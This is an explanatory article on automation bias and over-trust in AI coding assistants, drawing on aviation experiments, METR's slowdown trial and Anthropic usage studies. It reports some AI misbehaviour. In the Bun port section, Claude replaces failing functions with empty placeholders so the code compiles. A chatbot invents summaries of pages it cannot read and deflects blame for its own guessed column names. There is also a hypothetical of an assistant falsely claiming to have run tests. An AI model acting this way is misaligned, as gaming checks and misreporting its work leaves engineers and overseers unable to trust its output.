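# Automation bias and over-trust in AI coding assistants among engineers and managers

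## What automation bias means and how coding tools invite it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in the 1990s in aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to monitor the instruments alongside the pilots. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and named healthcare, law and public administration among the fields where it now matters. It also matters in software engineering. Many programmers work with a coding assistant, an AI tool that suggests, writes or explains code on request, and their managers set budgets and deadlines expecting such tools to work.

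Automation bias depends on the situation and is not a trait of gullible people. The same person, given the same evidence, judges worse when a machine has already offered an answer or has failed to raise an alarm it should have raised.

### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

A commission error is acting on wrong output from an automated system. Suppose a web library measures the length of a login session in minutes, according to its documentation. A coding assistant fills in 3600, the number of seconds in an hour, and the engineer accepts the line with the documentation open on another screen. The code runs without crashing, but users now stay logged in for two and a half days instead of one hour.

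An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, an engineer asks the assistant to check a change for security faults. The answer contains two remarks about naming and nothing about a new page that lets any visitor download any customer's invoices. The engineer would have checked permissions if no assistant had been available, but instead relies on the answer and approves the change.

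People can make a commission error because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and explain it away. The engineer with the login session may not have looked at the documentation, or may have read "minutes" and assumed the page was out of date. Making the evidence easier to see helps only when the engineer never looked.

Complacency, a related term, means watching an automated system less closely than it needs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of the experiments, links it to conditions in which manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. An engineer who answers messages while an AI tool edits files is in that position. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which concerns judgement rather than attention, and either can cause an omission error.

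### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

People miss things even without automation, so counting errors only among people who have an automated aid proves little. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared performance on a simulated flight task with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

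Eighty undergraduates, tested one at a time on a personal computer, used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or any of four gauges entered a red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds before returning to normal, and after that they could no longer respond. There were 100 such events across eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long.

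Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six, and on another six it displayed a directive that the map or gauges contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
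|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid announced nothing | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none to follow |
| Correct responses over all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The second row shows the main finding. Students with an aid missed six events two times in five, while students without one caught nearly all of them. The commission errors have no comparison group because students without the aid received no false directives to follow. These errors were common in the aided group, where only one student avoided all six and 23% made all six.

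The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this was true only on the twelve events where the aid failed. Over the whole session, the aided group gave about five more correct responses per hundred, because it gained about eleven on the ordinary events and lost about six on those twelve. This total gives every event equal weight. If a mistake on one of the twelve does twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the unaided group comes out ahead. A security hole that reaches customers plausibly does far more than twice the harm of a typing error that the next test catches, so an average gain in output doesn't show whether an imperfect tool is worth having.

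Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) sets out the explanations that Skitka and her co-authors favoured for why the students stopped watching gauges they knew to be perfect. People avoid mental effort when they can. They make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and they feel less responsible for the result. They also tend to defer to a machine as they would to an authority. The questionnaire gives some support to the point about responsibility, because students who agreed that the aid let them offload the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This only hints at a cause, since the aided group had about forty students and they filled in the questionnaire after the flights.

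### Trust and reliance

Students in the aided group underestimated the aid but still relied on it instead of watching for events themselves. It announced 94% of events, while their average estimate was about 81%. They gave these estimates after the session, and a failure may be easier to remember than a routine success, so their opinion of the aid could have been higher during the flights. Within the group, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued false directives tended to make fewer errors. The correlations Skitka reports support this, although one sentence in her summary states the reverse.

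Professional pilots showed a wider gap between opinion and action. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down because of the message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

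*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's much-used review of this research, distinguishes trust from reliance. It describes trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about what the automation can do, and reliance as a behaviour. Workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Put more simply for coding tools, trust is a belief about how reliable a tool is and reliance is acting on its output, so an engineer can have either without the other.

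| | Relies on the output | Does not rely on the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the tool** | Accepts a suggested function because she thinks it is right | Thinks the tool would get it right, but a client's contract forbids AI-written code |
| **Does not trust the tool** | Merges code she doubts, because the deadline is tonight or her manager counts her use of the tool | Discards the suggestion and writes the function herself |

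An engineer who merges code she doubts has no false belief to correct, so showing her the tool's error rate would not change what she does, though a different deadline might. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether engineers trust a tool or merge its code despite their doubts, so a manager who takes heavy use as a sign of trust may be mistaken.

Whether any of the four cells is an error depends on how reliable the tool is for the task. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and disuse with a paper mill where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. A programmer who rewrites correct suggestions by hand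 out of distrust is also an example of disuse. This is harder to notice than a bug because nobody reports the time a good tool would have saved. The flight experiment gives an idea of the size of the loss, since the unaided students missed about eleven responses that a mostly reliable aid would have helped them get right.

Calibration is the match between trust in a tool and its actual reliability. Over-trust means believing the tool is more reliable than it is for the task at hand, and under-trust means believing it is less reliable. Reliability varies from one task to another, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. A human colleague's skill at hard problems is a fair guide to their skill at easy ones. An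 engineer who sees an assistant solve an intricate algorithm, and therefore approves its change to a configuration file without careful review, is making the same inference about the assistant, where it may not hold.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks were not automated. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the people who arranged an engineer's work are partly responsible for the engineer's over-reliance.

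### Who corrects a wrong suggestion

The flight experiment is more than 25 years old, and its aid was a panel of warnings. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger randomised experiment on a task closer to deciding whether to accept an AI tool's answer. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these sentences themselves, without AI, to control which ones were wrong and how.

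The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. The researchers also told half of the participants that the most accurate tenth would get a 75 pence bonus. They then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

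Having to type a replacement made people correct fewer suggestions. They let more wrong ones through but also spoiled fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy on this mix of right and wrong suggestions was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a statistical model that allowed for age, attitudes and other differences, accuracy did not change. The same shift would be a loss where wrong suggestions do much more harm than needless corrections, as they often do in code. Rejecting an assistant's function usually means writing another one or asking again, while accepting it takes one keystroke.

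Attitudes towards AI were associated with larger differences. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey that appeared unrelated. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong suggestions and scored higher on accuracy than those with more favourable views, though they also changed more suggestions that were right. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the rest performed much like the people who were favourable to AI. The researchers also conjecture that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate automated systems, which is relevant to the companies that build these tools.

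Two results were unexpected. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no measurable difference to what people did afterwards, so there was no sign, at least over ten tables, that early success made people less careful. The bonus did not help either, though it was small and nine people in ten could not win it. Because no group worked without suggestions, the experiment shows which conditions go with accepting errors but not how many errors the suggestions caused.

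These findings may not carry over fully to engineers, because students earning course credit and online workers paid by the task have little stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks from their own field, and the studies with a similar match that did find the bias found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that participants' lack of reason to check carefully may explain much of what earlier studies found. This is a serious objection to applying the 41% and the 65% to a software team. However, the pilots were experts in a realistic simulator, and they still shut down a healthy engine. Automation bias therefore probably affects professionals too, but less strongly, and only studies of programmers can measure how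 much less.

### From code to release

Code reaches users by a fairly standard route. An engineer writes or changes files on her own machine and runs tests, which are small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. She then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code. An automated service usually then runs all of the team's tests again. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and either asks for alterations or approves it. The engineer merges the approved change into the shared code, which reaches users in a release. Some companies release within minutes of a merge, and others release every few weeks.

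Engineers who write their own code partly check it as they go, because they have to decide what each line is for, and so they usually know where the doubtful parts are. Coding assistants remove this check in stages. Autocomplete, the earliest form to spread widely, proposes the next line or the next few as the engineer types. She still decides what the program should do next and sees each fragment in its place, but she makes many small accept-or-reject judgements in an hour, each in a second or two. In a chat, she describes a problem and receives a whole function, which she reads and fits into her own files. A coding agent goes further and carries out a task of many steps, editing files and running commands itself. It may also write the tests, run them and open the pull request, so the engineer may first see the code when it is finished, as several hundred lines spread over a dozen files.

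By then her job resembles that of the student with the monitoring aid. A reliable but imperfect system does the work, and she has to notice when it goes wrong, often while busy with something else.

### What makes code easy to over-trust

Language models write tidy code, with sensible variable names, a conventional layout and a comment explaining each step. In code by human programmers, untidiness is a useful warning, because someone who rushed the names probably rushed the logic too. A model's code is equally tidy whether the logic is right or wrong, so the reader loses that warning. The errors that Beck and colleagues planted in their study give some idea of what a reader then overlooks. Participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that came from a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that came from the wrong row or column. When a figure was wrong only under the rules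 for what counts as a company's emissions, they caught 31%, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The session length of 3600 is an error of this last type, because it looks plausible to a reader who doesn't know the unit.

Engineers can also often run code as soon as the assistant writes it, which gives them evidence that a reader of legal or medical advice cannot get in a few seconds. If the assistant has invented a function, the program stops with an error message and the engineer learns something about the tool's reliability. In this respect programmers are better placed than most people to calibrate their trust. But a successful run shows only that the program worked on the inputs someone tried, and seeing it work on one input can feel about as convincing as seeing it work on a thousand.

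Code can work on its first run and still contain flaws that appear only under certain conditions. A booking system may give the last seat to two customers only when they click within the same fraction of a second. A database query may return correct results for every ordinary name but expose the whole customer table to an attacker who types a fragment of code into the search box. The gauge in the flight simulator was visibly red for ten seconds, but these flaws may not appear until months after release, when nobody remembers which lines an assistant suggested.

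The students also had instruments that were always right and did not depend on the aid, which an engineer usually lacks. In software the nearest equivalent is a good set of tests, and someone has to write them. If the engineer asks the same agent to write both a function and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that wrongly assumes the session length is in seconds will write a test that checks for 3600, and the test will pass.

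## How visible successes and hidden failures shape belief

When an AI agent's code passes a test, the engineer remembers a task that the agent finished without trouble. Much of what engineers believe about a coding tool comes from memories like this. These memories are a biased sample, because the tool's successes show up within seconds, while many of its failures show up weeks later, to someone else, or not at all.

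### Flaws that surface late

Public code gives some idea of the delay. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) made with five AI coding tools in 6,299 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each commit, counted the new problems on the changed lines, and looked for them in the latest version of the project.

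In one project, the coding agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable. The program failed whenever it reached that line, and 42 days passed before the maintainer fixed it. In a Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot wrote a database query that could let an attacker insert commands, and the query stayed in the code for several weeks. By the time someone fixes a fault like this, the person who accepted the code may be working on something else and never hear of it.

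Of the 464,900 problems Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to remain as those less than three months old, which suggests that maintainers remove most problems early or not at all. But nine in ten of the problems in the study were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Maintainers may see these and not care. The study did not compare this code with code that people wrote unaided, so it cannot show that AI tools leave more problems behind than people do. Its checkers would also miss errors of meaning like the session length error, which are probably the kind that stay hidden longest.

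Before a fault can lower trust in an assistant, someone also has to connect it with the tool. Liu and colleagues could count only commits where the tool was named in the project's records, and they note that AI use often leaves no reliable trace. A maintainer who finds a fault in unmarked code has no reason to attribute it to an assistant, so the fault gives the engineer who used one no reason to trust it less.

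### Apparent reliability

Apparent reliability is the share of a tool's outputs that look sound to the person judging it, including flawed ones whose flaws go unnoticed. Write *r* for the tool's true reliability, the share of its outputs that really are sound, and *v* for the share of flawed outputs whose flaw the person notices and traces to the tool. Then:

apparent reliability = r + (1 − r)(1 − v)

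Here *r* is the share of outputs that are sound, and (1 − r)(1 − v) is the share that are flawed but pass for sound. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Per 100 outputs | Sound | Flawed and noticed | Flawed and unnoticed | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.80, v = 0.25 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 0.95 |
| r = 0.80, v = 0.10 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 0.98 |
| r = 0.92, v = 0.25 | 92 | 2 | 6 | 0.98 |

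In the top row, an engineer's tool is right 80% of the time, but she notices only a quarter of its faults (*v* = 0.25), so she believes it is right 95% of the time. That belief leads her to check less, and *v* falls to 0.10. She now sees two faults per hundred outputs instead of five and concludes that the tool has improved, although only her checking has changed. In the bottom row, the tool has improved and she checks as carefully as she did at first, and she also sees two faults per hundred outputs.

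The formula leaves out sound outputs that people wrongly reject. It also treats all flaws alike, but *v* is close to 1 for code that crashes as soon as it runs and close to 0 for a security hole that no attacker has found. An engineer may therefore know quite accurately how often her assistant calls a function that doesn't exist, but have almost no idea how often it introduces a security hole.

More experience of the same kind doesn't correct the error. After 20 outputs in the top row, chance typically shifts the engineer's estimate about five percentage points above or below 95%. After 2,000, it shifts the estimate only half a point, so she is very sure of a figure that is 15 points too high. If she had checked just 20 outputs thoroughly enough to find every flaw, her estimate would typically be off by about nine points, but it would be centred on the true figure of 80%.

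A lower *v* can also reinforce itself. The engineer notices fewer flaws, so the tool seems more reliable, so she checks less and notices even fewer. This has a limit, because some flaws crash the program whether or not anyone is looking for them. After a bad outage, she may check more closely. If *v* rises to 0.50, she will see ten faults per hundred and think the tool has got worse, even though her estimate is now more accurate.

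Every step in this argument is arithmetic except the claim that people check less once a tool seems reliable. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this, but their experiment was short, and engineers use the same tool for months, which may be long enough for the effect to appear.

### Whether people check less with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) follows users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over a longer period. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to more than 40% by the 750th session. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Those with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and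 more experienced users did so in around 9%.

The rise in automatic approval looks like declining vigilance. Anthropic calls it a "steady accumulation of trust", and an engineer who no longer checks each action will miss some she would have stopped.

Anthropic's own interpretation is that experienced users have changed their way of supervising. A beginner approves every step in advance and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, people who had simply stopped paying attention would interrupt less often, and they interrupt nearly twice as often. This is a fair point, but interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance for several reasons:

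- Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, and someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt it. Some rise in interruptions would follow from the change of setting alone.
- Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a flaw. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.
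- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic raises this possibility itself.

The increase is also modest in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, says that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The evidence for declining vigilance has weaknesses too. Because manual approval was the default during the study, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting that never suited them. People who had bad results may also have stopped using the tool before their 750th session, which would leave a group with good reason to trust it. Neither figure measures *v*, because an engineer can approve every action automatically and still read every line of the finished code.

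Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

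This is direct evidence that people notice less as they see more harmless prompts. It doesn't show that trust in the tool is the cause, since boredom would have the same effect. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in people scoring low.

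A figure in the same announcement supports the idea of a change in supervision. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work. Some users presumably reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have caught an error. Even so, people who click through routine prompts evidently still read some of what the agent shows them.

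These findings are fairly strong evidence for one part of the loop, that engineers look at fewer of an agent's individual steps as they get used to it. They don't establish whether engineers also catch fewer flaws in the finished code, which matters most for *v*. Experience could just as well help engineers catch more flaws by teaching them where a tool tends to fail.

### Mistakes that people repeat

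If hidden failures sustain false beliefs, people should drop the false beliefs whose failures they can see and keep the rest. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this. The study used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that could only read and write text, so it could not fulfil any request to open web pages, run programs or draw pictures.

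An AI model screened 11,429 conversations about Python, a programming language, for requests of this type, and the researchers reviewed 754 candidates by hand. In 450 of them the user had apparently assumed an ability that the chatbot lacked. These were the most common assumptions:

| What the user expected the chatbot to do | Conversations | Chatbot explicitly said it could not | Users who repeated the request in another conversation |
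|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an image, sound or other non-text result | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |

Users find out at once that a text-only chatbot can't produce a picture, but it can respond as if it had read a web page. One user linked to a page of documentation and received "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another asked for a program to read a weather dataset at a web address, and the chatbot guessed the column names. When the program failed because those columns didn't exist, the chatbot advised the user to make sure the data had loaded correctly. The user noticed the failure, but this advice directed attention away from the chatbot's guess. In the formula, a flaw like this counts as unnoticed unless the user identifies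 its source.

Nobody in the sample asked for a picture in two separate conversations, while 26 of the 144 people who expected the chatbot to read online sources did so more than once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people may correct their expectations when a failure is visible. Another explanation they give, which their data cannot rule out, is that people who met a plain refusal stopped using the chatbot, while those who received convincing made-up answers came back.

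The chatbot refused calculation requests about as rarely as requests to read a web page, yet people repeated the calculation requests half as often, so the rate of refusal can't be the whole explanation. The results should also be read cautiously because the researchers told users apart by internet address, which is imperfect, and because a person who asks for something impossible may only be trying it out. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, which makes these mistakes less common, but an assistant that claims to have run a test when it hasn't would mislead an engineer in the same way.

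O'Brien and colleagues also cite a laboratory study of Copilot in which first-time users over-relied on it more often than experienced users did. Experience can evidently correct beliefs about a tool, and it should do so best where the tool's failures are easy to see.

### What the Bun port proves

Engineers also form beliefs from other people's successes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes one example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. He estimated that the job would take a small team a year, but he finished it in 11 days using Claude.

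Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns in Zig into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and two others, which had not seen the writer's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. He watched the process for most of those days, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

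Within minutes of starting, copies of Claude were interfering with each other's unsaved work. Later, when asked for code that would compile (pass the checks needed before it can run), Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and at first 972 test files failed. Two days later the number of failing files was down to 23, and the new version later passed on all six types of computer that Bun's team tests.

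Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its public release. However, other evidence also supports his account. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

A single case is enough to refute the claim that AI tools cannot translate half a million lines of code into working software, so anyone who still believed it in the summer of 2026 should have changed their mind. Sumner himself had not expected the translation to work.

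One team's success with an AI coding assistant does not show how often similar attempts fail. Suppose an engineer reads five accounts by teams that successfully ported code with an assistant. If failures go unreported, she would read the same five accounts whether one other team had failed or 495 had. People have less reason to write up a failure, and readers have less reason to share it. To estimate the failure rate, she would need a list of attempts compiled before the results were known.

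Bun was also an unusually favourable project. Its tests make about a million separate checks and are written in a language other than Zig or Rust, so they could check both the old and new versions. The old version also specified exactly what the new one should do. In terms of the formula, *v* was high, so Sumner learned much more about the quality of the code from the passing tests than an engineer learns from running a new feature once. But Bun's developers had used the same tests on the Zig version, and it still reached users with the crashes and memory leaks that made Sumner want to replace it.

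### When successes justify more trust

An output that looks sound is evidence of reliability, even if it might hide a flaw. Suppose an engineer thinks a new tool is equally likely to be 80% or 95% reliable. A sound-looking output is more likely if the tool is 95% reliable, so each one should move her towards that figure. How far it should move her depends on *v*, the share of flaws she notices. If she notices every flaw, about four sound-looking outputs in a row are enough to make 95% twice as likely as 80%. If she notices a quarter of the flaws, she needs about 18, and if she notices a tenth, about 46. She is right to trust the tool more after a good run, but her trust will grow much too quickly if she treats a glance as a full check.

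An engineer should also trust a tool more when it improves, and there is good reason to think coding tools have. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and success rates rose. An engineer who still judges these tools by her experience of early 2025 probably trusts them too little.

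Better tools would produce this fall, but so would users who notice fewer flaws. Users also turned to other work, with the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubling to 20%. Anthropic measured the success rates by having a model read each session and look for signs such as passing tests, saved code or a satisfied user. The company says it cannot see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. A session would therefore still count as a success if a flaw surfaced a month later, so this rate also measures apparent reliability. Better evidence of improvement comes from tests that don't depend on what users notice, such as those of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own.

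Timing can help show whether a tool has improved or its user has become less careful. If a tool starts to seem more reliable in the week a new model arrives, while the engineer checks as carefully as before, the model is the likely cause. A slow rise in apparent reliability over months with the same model is more ambiguous. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked without stopping. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes also contributed. It concludes that people give the agent less freedom than it could handle. That may be right, but the checking loop would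 also make trust grow without a new model.

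## How much faster developers feel and how much faster they are

An engineer who finishes a task with an assistant knows how long it took, but she can only guess how long it would have taken without one. Her perceived speed-up, meaning how much faster she says the assistant makes her, depends on that guess, so it can be wrong even if she catches every flaw in the code the assistant writes.

A randomised trial measures the difference in speed instead of relying on developers' estimates. Researchers randomly choose which tasks developers do with AI and which without, then compare the average times.

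### METR's trial in early 2025

Trials of earlier tools had mostly found gains. Across three workplace experiments with 4,867 developers, those with a code-completion assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to the Brazilian news report *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (Exame, 2026). But the number of completed tasks can also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having developers define each task before random assignment determined whether they could use AI on it.

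METR ran this trial from February to June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each and strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported how long each task took, including any changes after code review, and typically recorded their screens.

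The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. METR also asked outside specialists to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
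| Measured | +19% |

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% will think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8). She thinks she has saved about 30 minutes when she has lost 19.

The developers generally judged time fairly well, and went wrong only in estimating how long they would have worked without AI. Their forecasts gave a fair idea of which tasks would be long and which short, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The times they reported also agreed with the screen recordings. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports.

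Developers made this error even though they could see much of what went wrong, whereas other failures stay hidden and make a tool seem more reliable than it is. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the code away and wrote his own. On average, the developers still believed that the tool had saved them time.

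### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some support for five, unclear evidence on ten, and evidence against six. They warn that the trial was too small to test any explanation firmly.

One of the five is over-optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who knew that it was slowing her down could have stopped. In the terms used here, over-trust led to reliance. The other four concern the work itself:

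- The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to contribute. They lost more time on kinds of task they rated themselves experienced in.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that the AI tools handled such code badly. One described finding and removing odd changes in unrelated files.
- The tools were unreliable. More than half of the developers often had to make major changes to AI code, and checking and cleaning it took about 9% of their working time.
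- Much of what a maintainer knows is not written down anywhere. A model has no way of knowing that one strange-looking line must stay because old software depends on it.

One of the ten unclear explanations is a real alternative to over-trust, which is that developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. That would explain why they relied on a tool that slowed them down, but not why they said it had made them faster, unless they mistook ease for speed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a later case study, gives this idea little support. It found almost no correlation (0.11) between the hours that technical staff using coding agents said they had saved and how mentally tiring they found the work. However, this compares different people, and an individual may still think work went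 faster because it was easier.

The developers may also have been unskilled with AI. Most had used chatbots for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Two developers had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and their combined apparent gain from AI was roughly zero. One seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, and the other was slower. The study originally counted only the faster one as having that much experience, which readers could take as a sign that practice helps. After publication, the slower one told METR that he or she had misreported this experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours.

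The trial left eight further explanations open:

| Possible explanation | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| Developers used AI too much because they knew METR was studying it | Several said they sometimes did, but their results were not clearly different |
| They did more work per task with AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, a difference that could be chance, but those who reported doing extra work lost less time |
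| Their tasks were unusual | The tasks were real, but shorter than average |
| They did tasks without AI when they had more energy | They chose the order themselves, but nobody reported doing this |
| Heavy AI users declined to take part | Nobody raised this during recruitment |
| AI code needed more fixing after review | 15 minutes of fixes per task with AI and 9 without, which could be chance |
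| Waiting for the AI took too long | About 4% of working time |
| Cursor used too little computing power per request | Untested, though other studies found speed-ups with similar use |

The evidence counts against six possible explanations, most of which are faults in the experiment. Developers rarely broke the rules or ignored the AI when they could use it, and they mostly used the leading models of the time. An unfamiliar editor, abandoned tasks, the way of measuring time and the choice of statistical formula also could not explain the result.

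### How certain the slowdown is

METR's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2% to 39% slower. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced METR's analysis exactly from its public data. METR's formula for the interval suits groups larger than 16 people, so Lijo also used a jackknife, which recalculates the result 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time, to see how much it depends on any one of them. The jackknife interval runs from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect. In Lijo's simulated studies with 16 workers, jackknife intervals contained the true answer the intended 95% of the time.

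The size of the slowdown also depends on the kind of average. The 19% is the typical proportional increase in time per task. Total hours were 24% higher with AI, because times with AI varied more and long tasks weigh heavily in a total. Both figures adjust for the tasks done with AI happening to be a little harder. Without this adjustment, the difference in total hours is 34%, which METR also published.

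AI probably slowed these developers down. It is much more certain that they misjudged its effect, since neither interval is close to the 20% time saving they believed it gave them.

The averages don't show how often AI saved time. Lijo calculated that it could have done so on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is so wide because developers did each task once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long any single task would have taken the other way. An engineer judging her own speedup has the same problem, because she has to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. Assigning tasks at random lets researchers estimate the average effect, but not the effect on any single task.

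This also suggests why experience didn't correct the developers' beliefs. Suppose one of them ran her own trial, tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then timing the task. Task times in METR's data vary so much that, by a standard calculation, she would need about 400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. At two hours each, that is 20 weeks of full-time work, and a new model would probably be released before she finished.

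### Time saved by not checking

Measured time can be misleading too. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the original filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Judged by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

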